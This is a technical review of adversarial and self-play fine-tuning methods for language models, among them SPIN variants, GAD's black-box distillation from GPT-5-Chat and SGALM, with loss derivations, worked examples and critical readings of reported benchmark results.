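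When the two responses are the same, SPACE's loss is 1.39 if the new model gives that response the same probability as the old one, and 1.63 if the log-ratio is 1 or −1. SPACE therefore discourages the model from changing that probability, whereas SPIN's loss would stay the same if it changed.

Wang and colleagues trained the base model Mistral 7B and the Zephyr model that Chen and colleagues had used. They ran five rounds and averaged the scores from ten tests.

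| Model and method | Start | Iteration 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Mistral, SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| Zephyr, SPIN | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| Zephyr, SPACE | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |

SPIN peaked at iteration 2 with both models and then declined. SPACE improved throughout, but its advantage depends heavily on the starting model. With Zephyr, SPACE was only 0.2 points ahead when SPIN peaked, so most of its final lead came from avoiding SPIN's later decline. With Mistral, SPACE gained four points, while SPIN gained hardly anything. SPACE's largest improvement with Mistral was from 23.6 to 35.9 per cent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count.

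Wang and colleagues also tried pairing each reference response with three of the model's own answers. This raised Mistral's average score by about a point at iteration 0, but the advantage disappeared by iteration 2. Each round took 11.3 hours instead of 4.

### T-SPIN adds the first model's answers

T-SPIN, from an overlapping team, compares three responses to each prompt. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, keep an answer $y_0$ from the initial model and use it in every later round. Their loss is

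$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(\alpha\ln p(y) - \alpha\ln p(y')\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\ln p(y') - \alpha\ln p(y_0)\big)\big]$$

where $p$ is the model in training. The first term prefers the reference response to the current answer, and the second prefers the current answer to the initial one. In one example the prompt asks for a thank-you card to an organisation that helped in a crisis. The initial model replied with a list of ten questions about the organisation, while the version at iteration 2 wrote a proper letter that closely resembled the reference. The first term can teach little from two similar letters, but the second can still contrast a letter with a list of questions.

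T-SPIN's loss also leaves out the previous model's probabilities. SPIN rewards a response for becoming more likely than it was under the previous model, even if it is still unlikely. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the reference response from −120 to −110 and that of the model's own answer from −80 to −78. The reference response gets the larger reward, but the model is still far more likely to write its own answer. At iteration 1 of SPIN, nearly half of the training examples showed this mismatch. T-SPIN compares the log-probabilities of the two responses directly, which also saves the memory needed for a frozen copy of the previous model.

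In theory, this change can undo much of the model's progress. In the example with two responses, suppose the model has risen from 50 per cent to the reference source's 80. With the values that Wang and colleagues used, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, minimising T-SPIN's loss exactly would move it back to about 54 per cent. Each response now appears in the first term as often in the reference role as in the other, so that term pushes the two towards equal probability, and the second term is too weak to prevent this. SPIN and SPACE would both leave the model at 80. Real training stops well short of the minimum, and the drift did not show up in the test scores.

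The averages below again cover ten tests, but not the same ten as for SPACE.

| Model and method | Start | Iteration 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Zephyr, T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| Mistral, SPIN | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
| Mistral, T-SPIN | 42.51 | 42.71 | 43.32 | 43.56 | 44.90 | 45.02 |

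Without the second term, Zephyr ended at 41.79, so the initial model's answers were worth about 1.7 points.

The comparison may understate SPIN's performance. In both the SPACE and T-SPIN papers, each round uses 50,000 answers from the latest version of the model. If the SPIN runs did the same, they lacked the older answers that Chen and colleagues had mixed in and that Alami and colleagues found to matter. SPIN's results also vary considerably between runs. At iteration 1, Mistral scored 32.9 per cent on GSM8K in the SPACE paper and 39.7 in the T-SPIN paper, from the same starting score of 37.7. That gap is larger than most differences between methods.

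Ordinary SFT did better in these experiments than Chen and colleagues' results would suggest. After training on all 200,000 UltraChat examples, Zephyr scored 42.01 and Mistral 44.17, above every SPIN result in the table and a little below T-SPIN's final scores. Wang and colleagues stress that T-SPIN used only a quarter of the data. This is misleading for Zephyr, because it had already been trained on the full set before T-SPIN began. The comparison is fairer for Mistral, which had not been trained on that set beforehand.

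After two passes of SFT on only the 50,000 examples that SPIN had used, Zephyr scored 40.65, almost the same as SPIN after five rounds. T-SPIN scored 42.56 after two rounds.

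## How Lion and GAD set a student against a proprietary teacher

SPIN called its reference responses human, although OpenAI's models had written them. Two other adversarial methods openly use a proprietary teacher and try to get more from it than ordinary distillation does. In Lion, from May 2023, ChatGPT identifies the requests on which the student does worst and writes more like them. Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), from November 2025, trains a discriminator to tell GPT-5-Chat's responses from the student's and uses the discriminator's score as the student's reward.

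### Lion's three stages

Alpaca used a training set fixed before training began, so the data could not be adjusted to LLaMA's weaknesses. *Lion* (Jiang, Chan and colleagues, 2023) starts from Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and generates new ones based on the weaknesses of its student, LLaMA 7B or 13B. ChatGPT answers instructions, grades answers and writes new instructions, using a separate prompt for each task.

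In the imitation stage, ChatGPT answers the instructions and the student learns from the answers by supervised fine-tuning.

In the discrimination stage, ChatGPT and the student both answer every instruction collected so far, and ChatGPT scores the two answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. It scores them twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because model judges tend to favour one position. An instruction counts as hard if the two models' average scores differ by at least 1.0. For example, if ChatGPT's answer gets 9 and 8 and the student's gets 7 and 6, the averages are 8.5 and 6.5, so the instruction is hard. In the first round, the hard instructions tended to be complex tasks such as mathematics and programming.

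In the generation stage, ChatGPT uses a hard instruction to write a new one of the same type in the same field. It also uses easy instructions to write new ones on rarer subjects, to keep the set varied and stop the student from forgetting what it has learned. The new instructions go through the same ROUGE-L filter that Self-Instruct uses, and each round adds 3,000 of each kind. The student then trains on them. Three rounds bring the total to 70,000.

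Jiang and colleagues describe Lion's training as a game in which training the student narrows the gap with its teacher and new instructions are meant to widen it. But the discriminator is ChatGPT with a grading prompt. It isn't trained, and its scores are never used as a reward. The student always learns by copying ChatGPT's answers, and the scores affect only which instructions come next. Ideally, the game should end when the discriminator can no longer tell the two models apart. Equal scores are a weaker condition, since two very different answers can both deserve an 8.

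Choosing requests this way helped. The table shows how the 7B student's results changed with the mix of new instructions. The first column gives the score GPT-4 assigned to its answers on Vicuna's 80 questions, as a percentage of ChatGPT's score. The other two give its accuracy on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| New instructions based on | Vicuna's questions | AGIEval | BIG-Bench Hard |
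|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ones only | 89.6 | 24.3 | 30.8 |
| Half hard, half easy | 93.8 | 26.3 | 32.0 |
| Easy ones only | 90.0 | 22.1 | 24.3 |

### Lion against Vicuna

The 13B version of Lion did better than Vicuna 13B, which also learned from about 70,000 examples of ChatGPT's writing.

| Model | Vicuna's questions | AGIEval | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 92.6 | 29.3 | 23.3 |
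| Lion 13B | 98.4 | 34.2 | 36.2 |
| ChatGPT | 100 | 47.2 | 48.9 |

The scores in the first column are inflated for every model, as they were in Vicuna's own evaluation. Even LLaMA 13B without any instruction tuning gets 68.7 per cent. On the two tests with known answers, Lion reached about three quarters of ChatGPT's accuracy.

Lion's largest lead, on BIG-Bench Hard, is probably inflated. On a logic task with seven options, Vicuna scored 1.2 per cent, when guessing would give about 14. The scoring counted only the first capital letter of each response, so an answer that began with "The" was marked wrong even if the correct option followed. Vicuna may often have failed only because of the format of its answers. Jiang and colleagues also took Vicuna's scores from another team's paper. AGIEval is the safer comparison, because Vicuna's average there is above chance.

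Training one Lion student took about 450,000 requests to ChatGPT and cost almost $900, nearly twice as much as Alpaca's data. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, presents Lion as a way to overcome reliance on hand-curated datasets or proprietary models. But closed models generated Lion's instructions and responses, selected the hard examples and judged the open-ended answers, and only the starting model, LLaMA, came from elsewhere.

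### How GAD turns a teacher's text into a reward

Lion never trains its student on the student's own responses. In supervised fine-tuning, a student predicts each token after text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, mistakes included. On-policy training avoids this mismatch by training the student on responses it writes itself. An open-weight teacher can supply its own probability for every token in those responses, but a proprietary service typically returns only text.

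Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, replaced the missing probabilities with a discriminator's score. Their discriminator $D$ starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives a whole response one number. The two models train against each other on

$$\max_G \min_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln \sigma\big(D(y_t) - D(y_s)\big)\big]$$

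where $y_t$ is the teacher's response to a request and $y_s$ is the response of the student $G$. The discriminator lowers this quantity by scoring the teacher's response above the student's. It is the usual loss for a reward model, with the teacher's response always marked as better. The discriminator in Goodfellow and colleagues' game judges each sample on its own. When Ye and colleagues tried that version with a 3B student, its test score was 47.9 instead of 48.9.

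The student raises the same quantity by getting higher scores for its own responses. No gradient can pass through its choice of tokens, so the score serves as a reward, as it did in SeqGAN. The reinforcement-learning method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same request. For each request, the training loop works as follows:

1. The student writes eight responses.
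2. The discriminator scores them, and GRPO makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.
3. The discriminator trains on eight pairs, each made up of one of these responses and the teacher's.

GRPO weights response $i$ by its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its score and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose, for simplicity, that the student writes four responses with scores of 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, while the teacher's response scores 2.0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The first response becomes more likely, the last less likely, and the middle two get no push.

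The discriminator's loss on the four pairs is 0.47, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.08, averaging 0.24. The first response came closest to passing for the teacher's, so it has the largest loss and changes the discriminator most. If the discriminator misclassifies a response as the teacher's, training therefore makes it less likely to repeat the error.

### Warm-up

Both models need a warm-up before adversarial training. For one pass through the data, the student trains on the teacher's responses by ordinary fine-tuning, while the discriminator learns to distinguish those responses from the student's. Two passes of adversarial training follow. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct performed when either half of the warm-up was left out. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the last column averages the scores on three sets of requests from sources not used in training.

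| Training | Requests like the training data | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD, student not warmed up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD, discriminator not warmed up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Starting the game with an unprepared discriminator gave worse results than ordinary distillation. According to Ye and colleagues, an unprepared student's responses differed so much from the teacher's at first that the discriminator could separate them too easily. The 3B student also did worse with a 7B discriminator than with a 3B one.

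*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that GAD gained less than other on-policy methods in its experiments, and suggests a similar explanation. When a student starts far from its teacher, as in mathematics without a reasoning stage, the discriminator may soon tell their responses apart easily, and its scores then differ little between student responses.

GRPO may then make this problem worse because it divides by the spread of the scores. Scores of 0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01 give exactly the same advantages as the four in the example above, so differences that are mostly noise can affect the student's training as much as real ones. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) also identifies the step from scores to advantages as GAD's main difficulty.

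### Results with GPT-5-Chat as teacher

Ye and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's responses to about 200,000 requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M-Clean, a set of real conversations with chatbots. Their students were five open-weight models that were already tuned. GPT-4o also answered each test request, then scored both its own answer and the student's. A score of 50 means the student did as well as GPT-4o. The main test used 500 other requests from the same collection. The "other" columns show averages over Dolly, Self-Instruct's user-oriented tasks and Vicuna's questions.

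| Student | LMSYS, before | LMSYS, distilled | LMSYS, GAD | Other, before | Other, distilled | Other, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

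GAD did better than ordinary distillation with every student. Its advantage was clearest on unfamiliar requests, where ordinary distillation barely helped the Qwen models and slightly harmed the largest. Human annotators separately compared answers from three of the students. They preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in almost every match-up, and the alternative less than 30 per cent of the time.

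The students fine-tuned by ordinary distillation shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than the GAD students did, but scored lower. Ye and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning memorises the teacher's phrasing while GAD picks up its broader style. In a toy experiment, the teacher's outputs clustered around several values, but the student could form only one cluster. Fine-tuning spread the student's outputs thinly across all the values, while GAD concentrated them on some that the teacher actually produced.

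GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7 on the LMSYS requests and 49.8 on the others, so the 14B student slightly outscored its teacher on both. A student trained only to imitate its teacher should at best tie with it. The test also barely distinguishes between strong models. On the unfamiliar requests, the 14B model was within 0.3 points of GPT-5-Chat before any training, though the two were probably not that close in ability.

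Length may explain part of the result, because the scores are not length-controlled. On the LMSYS requests, the 14B student's responses averaged 322 tokens before training and 439 after GAD, an increase of more than a third, while GPT-5-Chat's averaged 329. Ye and colleagues nevertheless write that GAD keeps the original model's length distribution.

The team also used GPT-4o's scores to choose which version of each model to report. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, about 48 in a full run, and picked the highest-scoring one whose responses were of acceptable length. The highest of 48 noisy scores is partly luck, so if the team chose checkpoints using the test requests, all the trained models' scores are somewhat too high. This affects the comparison between methods less, because the team selected checkpoints the same way in every experiment.

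### Why the discriminator has to keep learning

Ye and colleagues also tried freezing the discriminator. After the student's warm-up, they trained a discriminator on the student's responses for two passes, then used it as a fixed reward model. After about 300 steps the student had learned to exploit it, writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that were nothing like the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

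A formula helps to explain the difference. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the ideal score under GAD's loss is

$$D^*(y) = \ln \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{p_{\text{student}}(y)} + c$$

where $c$ depends only on the request. Take the earlier example of a request with two possible responses, where the teacher gives the first one 80 per cent of the time and the student 50. Leaving out $c$, the scores are ln 1.6, or 0.47, and ln 0.4, or −0.92. The student therefore learns to give the first response more often.

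If the discriminator is frozen, those scores never change. The first response still scores higher when the student gives it 80 per cent of the time, so training keeps pushing the student towards 100. A discriminator updated along with the student would push it back from 90 per cent, because the first response would then score −0.12 and the second 0.69. In practice, a frozen discriminator is also less reliable because it has not been trained on the strange responses that the student later produces.

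A discriminator that learns only from the latest responses can also forget. Ma and colleagues describe a student whose bad answers shift from made-up facts to unhelpful refusals. The discriminator then gets no new examples of made-up facts, and the student can start making up facts again. To prevent this, they take half of the discriminator's training pairs from earlier versions of the student, much as SPIN's published code mixes answers from two versions. The student still learns only from its new responses.

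They retrained two GAD students on the GPT-5-Chat responses that Ye and colleagues had released. Using older answers raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points over standard GAD, depending on the student and the judge. The discriminator did worse than chance on the current student's responses only once, compared with six times before.

Training the discriminator on older answers also shifts the student's target. Suppose the student now gives the first response 80 per cent of the time, as the teacher does, but half of the discriminator's student examples date from when it did so 50 per cent of the time. The first response then makes up 65 per cent of those examples. The discriminator's ideal scores for the two responses are 0.21 and −0.56, which push the student past 80 per cent. In Ma and colleagues' theory, reusing older answers is therefore guaranteed to help only if it adds less bias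 than the noise it removes. They keep only recent answers, which should make the bias fade as the student settles.

### Distillation without the game

The case for a continuing game is weaker than GAD's results suggest. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left out the discriminator. Each student answered the requests once before training and was then warmed up on GPT-5-Chat's responses. It was next trained with DPO, using the teacher's response as the chosen half of each pair and the student's original answer as the rejected half. The method is close to a single round of SPIN with GPT-5-Chat's responses as the reference.

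SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set. It also trained ten times faster and used 27 per cent less memory, because it needs no second model and no new responses during training. GAD's gain may therefore come more from showing the student its own answers beside the teacher's than from updating the comparison at every step.

SODA assumes that the student's original answers are almost always worse than the teacher's. This is reasonable for a 3B student of GPT-5-Chat, but it would fail for a student close to its teacher's level. Such a student is also where a discriminator that adapts to the student as it trains should be most useful.

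### Whether the teacher has to be proprietary

GAD can use any source of good responses, not just GPT-5-Chat, because it needs only one stored response for each request and no further access to the teacher. Ye and colleagues tested this by training the two Llama students on responses from the open-weight Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

| Student and test | Before | GAD with GPT-5-Chat | GAD with Qwen2.5 14B |
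|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, LMSYS | 44.0 | 48.1 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, other requests | 46.6 | 48.8 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LMSYS | 46.9 | 50.3 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, other requests | 47.6 | 49.5 | 50.0 |

The open-weight teacher gave most of the same improvement, and the 8B student did slightly better with it on unfamiliar requests. A developer who used it would also avoid OpenAI's terms on competing models. However, GPT-4o's scores separate strong models poorly, so they might not show an advantage of GPT-5-Chat on harder tasks.

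*AAPA* (Qian, An and colleagues, 2025) describes its reference responses as coming from an expert, which in the main experiments is another open-weight model, Qwen3-235B. The students learn by reinforcement learning to follow instructions that a program can check, and the main reward is the result of that check. A small extra reward favours responses that resemble the expert's. It is computed by POLAR, an existing reward model that estimates whether two responses are likely to have the same source. POLAR stays fixed during training, so the name "adversarial" fits the method only loosely.

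The extra term raised a 0.6B student's average on two instruction-following tests from 74.1 to 79.6, and a 4B student's from 86.9 to 88.2. But resemblance in meaning may not explain the gains. On one of the tests, IFEval, the 4B student scored 87.1 without the term and 88.5 with it. When Qian and colleagues replaced POLAR with two simple measures of length, the student scored 88.2 and 89.7.

The extra term also did little to prevent exploitation. In another experiment, a reward model replaced the checking program. Without the term, the 0.6B student's average fell from 56.6 before training to 16.7 two thirds of the way through the data. With the term, it still fell to 19.6.

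Qian and colleagues also used the datasets' reference answers in place of Qwen3-235B's. A 0.6B base model then scored 79.0, compared with 76.3 without the term. Humans probably didn't write these answers either, since the paper credits one of its three datasets to the Magpie team.

### Human poems as the reference

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) comes closer to adversarial training on human responses. It uses one Qwen2.5 model as both student and critic. The student reasons about a question and answers it. The critic receives this answer alongside an expert's, reasons about the two, and either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie.

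In the mathematics experiments, the critic receives a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer and 0.55 for declaring a tie. A random guess between the two answers averages 0.5, so the critic does best to declare a tie whenever its chance of being right is below 55 per cent. The student receives 1 if the critic picks its answer as the expert's and 0.6 if the critic declares a tie, so it can keep receiving a steady reward once its answers are as good as the expert's.

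Half of the critic's examples come from the student's earlier answers, for the same reason as in Ma and colleagues' method. Without these earlier answers, the student cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected, until the critic rated every comparison a tie. A 1.5B student's accuracy in mathematics was 35.4 per cent without them and 41.3 per cent with them.

Cai and colleagues tried three tasks, each with a different source of expert answers. In Countdown, the student has to combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 wrote the expert solutions. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6, for example, the student found 48/(19 − (11 + 6)) on its twentieth attempt. For DeepMath, a set of varied mathematics problems, the expert answers were the dataset's known solutions. For poetry, they were about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and, for poetry,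 the win rate against the original poem.

| Task and student | Before | Fine-tuned on expert answers | Adversarial training | Reinforcement learning with a checking program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

The mathematics results are good evidence that a critic can learn to do much of what an answer-checking program does. When a problem has one right answer, the student's most reliable way to have its answer mistaken for the expert's is to be correct, and the critic can identify a wrong answer as the student's by finding the error. On DeepMath, three rounds of DPO that always preferred the expert's answer, a procedure much like SPIN, scored at most 36.9 per cent, which was worse than the model scored without training.

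Poetry is the better test of human references, because no program can check whether a poem is right. Adversarial training raised the win rate to 25 per cent, more than four times that of ordinary fine-tuning on the same poems. But GPT-5 both wrote the prompt for each poem and judged the results, and no human readers checked its judgments.

Training was also less stable than in mathematics. The rewards of both student and critic fluctuated, and the student's score on held-out prompts fluctuated with them as it rose. Cai and colleagues leave open whether the instability was a fault in the method or a sign that many different poems can answer the same prompt equally well.

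## How SGALM makes one model both generator and discriminator

Cai and colleagues used one model as both student and critic because sharing saves memory and, in their view, helps the model generalise. SGALM (Self-Generative Adversarial LLM), which Wu and colleagues published in February 2026, also uses one model for two roles, the generator and the discriminator in Goodfellow and colleagues' original adversarial game. The model writes complete examples, each with a request and a response, and judges whether an example is real. The method starts from a tuned model and a set of real examples, and uses no proprietary teacher, separate reward model or preference labels.

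### Two prompts for one model

The prompt for generating an example contains four real examples, drawn at random, and an instruction to write another that follows the pattern. One prompt for GSM8K, a school mathematics test, starts with a solved problem about a bakery that has 8 indoor and 12 outdoor tables with three chairs each. After training, the model wrote a problem about a garden club that planted 5 rows of 6 tulips last week and will plant two more rows this week than last. Its solution multiplies 7 by 6 and correctly gives 42.

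The prompt resembles Self-Instruct's. Choosing the examples at random provides variety, as random noise does for an image generator. GSM8K's 7,470 training problems allow about 130 trillion sets of four. Even the 120 training examples from MBPP, a set of Python exercises, allow about 8 million.

To judge an example, the same model gets a prompt that describes it as a content detector. The prompt asks for one word, "Real" if a human wrote the text or "Fake" if a language model did. The score is the relative probability of the two words:

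$$D(z) = \frac{P(\text{Real} \mid z)}{P(\text{Real} \mid z) + P(\text{Fake} \mid z)}$$

Here $z$ is the whole example. If the model gives "Real" a probability of 0.6 and "Fake" 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

Wu and colleagues rejected two other designs. They argue that adding an extra output for the score, as in a reward model, would interfere with the model's general behaviour. Asking the model to write a number would first require training on scored examples. Their score needs neither an extra output nor scored examples, and it varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can adjust it directly.

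### Why each update freezes the other role

In each round, the model generates as many examples as the real set contains, and two updates follow. The discriminator update minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\mathbb{E}[\ln D(z)] - \mathbb{E}[\ln(1 - D(z'))]$$

where $z$ is a real example and $z'$ a generated one. With scores of 0.9 for the real example and 0.6 for the generated one, the loss is 0.11 + 0.92, or about 1.02. If training changes the scores to 0.95 and 0.3, it falls to 0.41.

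The generator update minimises $\mathbb{E}[\ln(1 - D(z'))]$, which favours examples that the discriminator scores as real. Gradients cannot pass through the choice of tokens, so Wu and colleagues turn the score into a reward, $-\ln(1 - D(z'))$, as in SeqGAN. For example, generated examples with scores of 0.6 and 0.2 have rewards of 0.92 and 0.22. Standardising the rewards within this batch of two gives 1 and −1, so the update makes the first example more likely and the second less likely.

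Because the generator and discriminator share the same parameters, the model could lower the discriminator's loss by writing worse examples, which are easier to spot, or lower the generator's loss by calling everything "Real". Wu and colleagues prevent both with a frozen copy of the model, which supplies the generated examples during the discriminator update and the scores during the generator update.

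Freezing a role removes it from the training objective, but training the other role can still change it. When Wu and colleagues ran only the discriminator update for four rounds, the generator's output still changed. The Kullback-Leibler divergences between successive rounds added up to 5.89, about half of the 11.92 measured with both updates.

### What the convergence proof assumes

The main theoretical result extends Goodfellow and colleagues' proof to language models, showing that the best generator matches the real data. The quality of the real examples therefore limits the quality of the generated ones, as in SPIN.

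The proof assumes that the model has unlimited capacity, enough to represent both the ideal discriminator and the true distribution. This assumption is stronger here than in the original game because one set of parameters has to represent both. The proof also assumes that each update runs until it converges, whereas each round in the experiments made a single pass through the data.

A further result addresses a problem particular to SGALM, which is that the generator always has four examples in its prompt but users give the finished model a bare question. Wu and colleagues assume that a model with examples in its prompt selects the best domain based on how well each one explains the examples and how probable it was beforehand, then generates text from that domain. From this they derive that a converged model matches the real distribution even without examples.

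The derivation requires "enough" examples, and four may be too few. Suppose the model initially assigns some other domain 1,000 times the probability of the right one, and each example is twice as likely under the right one. Four examples multiply the odds in favor of the right domain by only 16. It takes ten examples, which multiply the odds by 1,024, to make the right domain more probable.

The proof then requires every rival domain to have some real example that fits the rival so much better that it would mislead the model. Because the distributions are continuous, Wu and colleagues infer that such an example exists, but continuity does not guarantee it. The conclusion is also too strong to describe a useful assistant, because it gives every other domain a probability of zero. Without a prompt, a model that had converged on GSM8K would write only school mathematics.

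### Results in mathematics, science and programming

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on GSM8K, MBPP and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions with 1,120 training examples. People wrote the reference examples in all three datasets, unlike those SPIN used. The starting model was already a tuned assistant that, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), beat two somewhat larger models in mathematics and coding.

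The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last four rows compare SGALM with versions that used only one of the updates or split the roles between two models.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.95 ± 1.24 | 48.04 ± 1.46 | 72.37 ± 1.56 |
| SFT | 68.61 ± 1.26 | 51.39 ± 1.43 | 71.60 ± 1.95 |
| Self-Instruct | 68.40 ± 1.23 | 51.65 ± 1.48 | 71.98 ± 1.74 |
| Self-rewarding | 68.83 ± 1.24 | 48.01 ± 1.48 | 73.15 ± 1.95 |
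| SPIN | 69.29 ± 1.24 | 48.85 ± 1.42 | 71.21 ± 1.10 |
| Discriminator update only | 69.83 ± 1.23 | 49.24 ± 1.46 | 73.15 ± 1.56 |
| Generator update only | 70.58 ± 1.25 | 52.58 ± 1.41 | 73.54 ± 1.95 |
| Two separate models | 72.65 ± 1.24 | 51.65 ± 1.45 | 76.26 ± 1.10 |
| SGALM | 72.71 ± 1.23 | 53.02 ± 1.45 | 75.10 ± 1.95 |

SGALM improved on the starting model by 4.8, 5.0 and 2.7 points. The gains on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge are probably real, since the margins of error for these two are about one standard error, judging by the number of test questions. The gain on MBPP could be chance. SGALM's lead over the best alternative is less certain. On ARC-Challenge, it beats Self-Instruct by 1.4 points, about one margin of error. On GSM8K, the closest competitor, which trains on the model's own answers without an outside reward, reached 69.77.

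Learning the expected answer format probably explains little of the gain on GSM8K, because SFT on the same problems also teaches that format and added only 0.7 points. New questions may matter more. Methods that only generated new answers to the existing GSM8K questions, including SPIN, fell below the starting model before the fourth round, while those that also generated new questions stayed above it.

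Training only the discriminator raised GSM8K accuracy by 1.9 points, although the model got no reward for writing better solutions. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the abilities to recognise and produce good examples overlap. Training only the generator did better on all three tests, and on ARC-Challenge it came within half a point of the full method.

Training two separate models took roughly twice the resources. They tied with SGALM on GSM8K, did worse on ARC-Challenge and did better on MBPP. Wu and colleagues suggest that a 3B model lacks the capacity for both roles on the hardest task, and predict that larger models would gain more from sharing. This would mean that the proof's assumption of unlimited capacity fails in practice, but all the differences are small enough to be noise. Other evidence favours separate models. *SPADE* (2026) reports that R-Zero, which trains one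 copy of a model to set problems and another to solve them, did better with two copies than with one shared model, but stopped improving after a few rounds.

These tests measure reasoning and programming. Wu and colleagues use "alignment" to mean fitting a model's output to a dataset. The results don't show whether SGALM makes an assistant more honest, better at handling vague requests or more likely to refuse harmful ones.

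### Why the discriminator kept winning

In theory, the game ends with the discriminator giving every example a score of 0.5. In the GSM8K experiment, the scores for real and generated problems moved apart instead. Before training, the model rated almost everything as real, and both kinds of problem averaged 0.99. After one round, the real problems averaged more than 0.9 and the generated ones less than 0.2. By the fourth round, the averages in a sample were 0.94 for real problems and 0.07 for generated ones. If the discriminator were ideal, a score of 0.07 would mean the problem was about 13 times as likely under the generator as under the real source. The proof of convergence therefore doesn't describe the model that achieved the results above.

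The discriminator gave unseen real problems similar scores, so it had not simply memorised the training set. Wu and colleagues could not find how it recognised the generated problems, but their printed examples suggest one clue. The real ones start a new line with "A:" before the solution, while both examples from the trained generator have a blank line instead. This can't be the only clue, because one of those two, the tulip problem, still scored 0.91.

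GAD uses a warm-up to keep its generator and discriminator balanced. Developers of ordinary adversarial networks can also weaken one network or strengthen the other, but SGALM can't do this because one model plays both roles. Wu and colleagues instead standardise the rewards so that even small differences between low scores provide a training signal. The average score of generated examples rose after the first round, but standardisation can magnify noise, as it can in GAD.

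The discriminator judges where an example came from, so a low score doesn't reliably mean the example is bad. Correctness affects the score only to the extent that it helps to tell real examples from generated ones. The lowest-scoring generated example is a problem about how many widgets a factory must add to reach a new ratio. The answer is 72, but the solution uses the wrong equations and arrives at 0 = 12,960. However, the discriminator also gave a low score, 0.0019, to a real problem about a painter's earnings, whose short solution is correct.

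Another warning sign is that 28 per cent of the generated problems open with "A bakery". Wu and colleagues argue that the generator had not collapsed onto a few outputs, a known risk of adversarial training. They point out that no two examples were identical, that only 10 per cent began "A bakery makes" and 1.25 per cent "A bakery makes cupcakes", and that the untrained model showed a similar tendency. This rules out the worst form of collapse, but it does not show that the generator matches GSM8K. For that, bakeries would have to be about as common in the real problems, and Wu and colleagues do not report how common they are.

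### SGALM as a source of training data

The trained model can also write data for another student. Wu and colleagues had it generate eight times as many GSM8K problems as they needed and kept the highest-scoring eighth. They added these to the real training set and used SFT to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. That student scored 50.72 per cent before training and 57.16 per cent after training on the real data alone. The other methods in the table used the original 3B model to generate data. All margins are about 1.4 points.

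| Source of added examples | 7,470 added | 14,940 added | 29,880 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 57.83 | 57.04 | 54.25 |
| New answers to real questions, chosen by majority vote | 58.06 | 58.03 | 57.65 |
| Self-Instruct questions, answers chosen by majority vote | 57.95 | 58.82 | 57.80 |
| SGALM | 58.25 | 59.56 | 59.73 |

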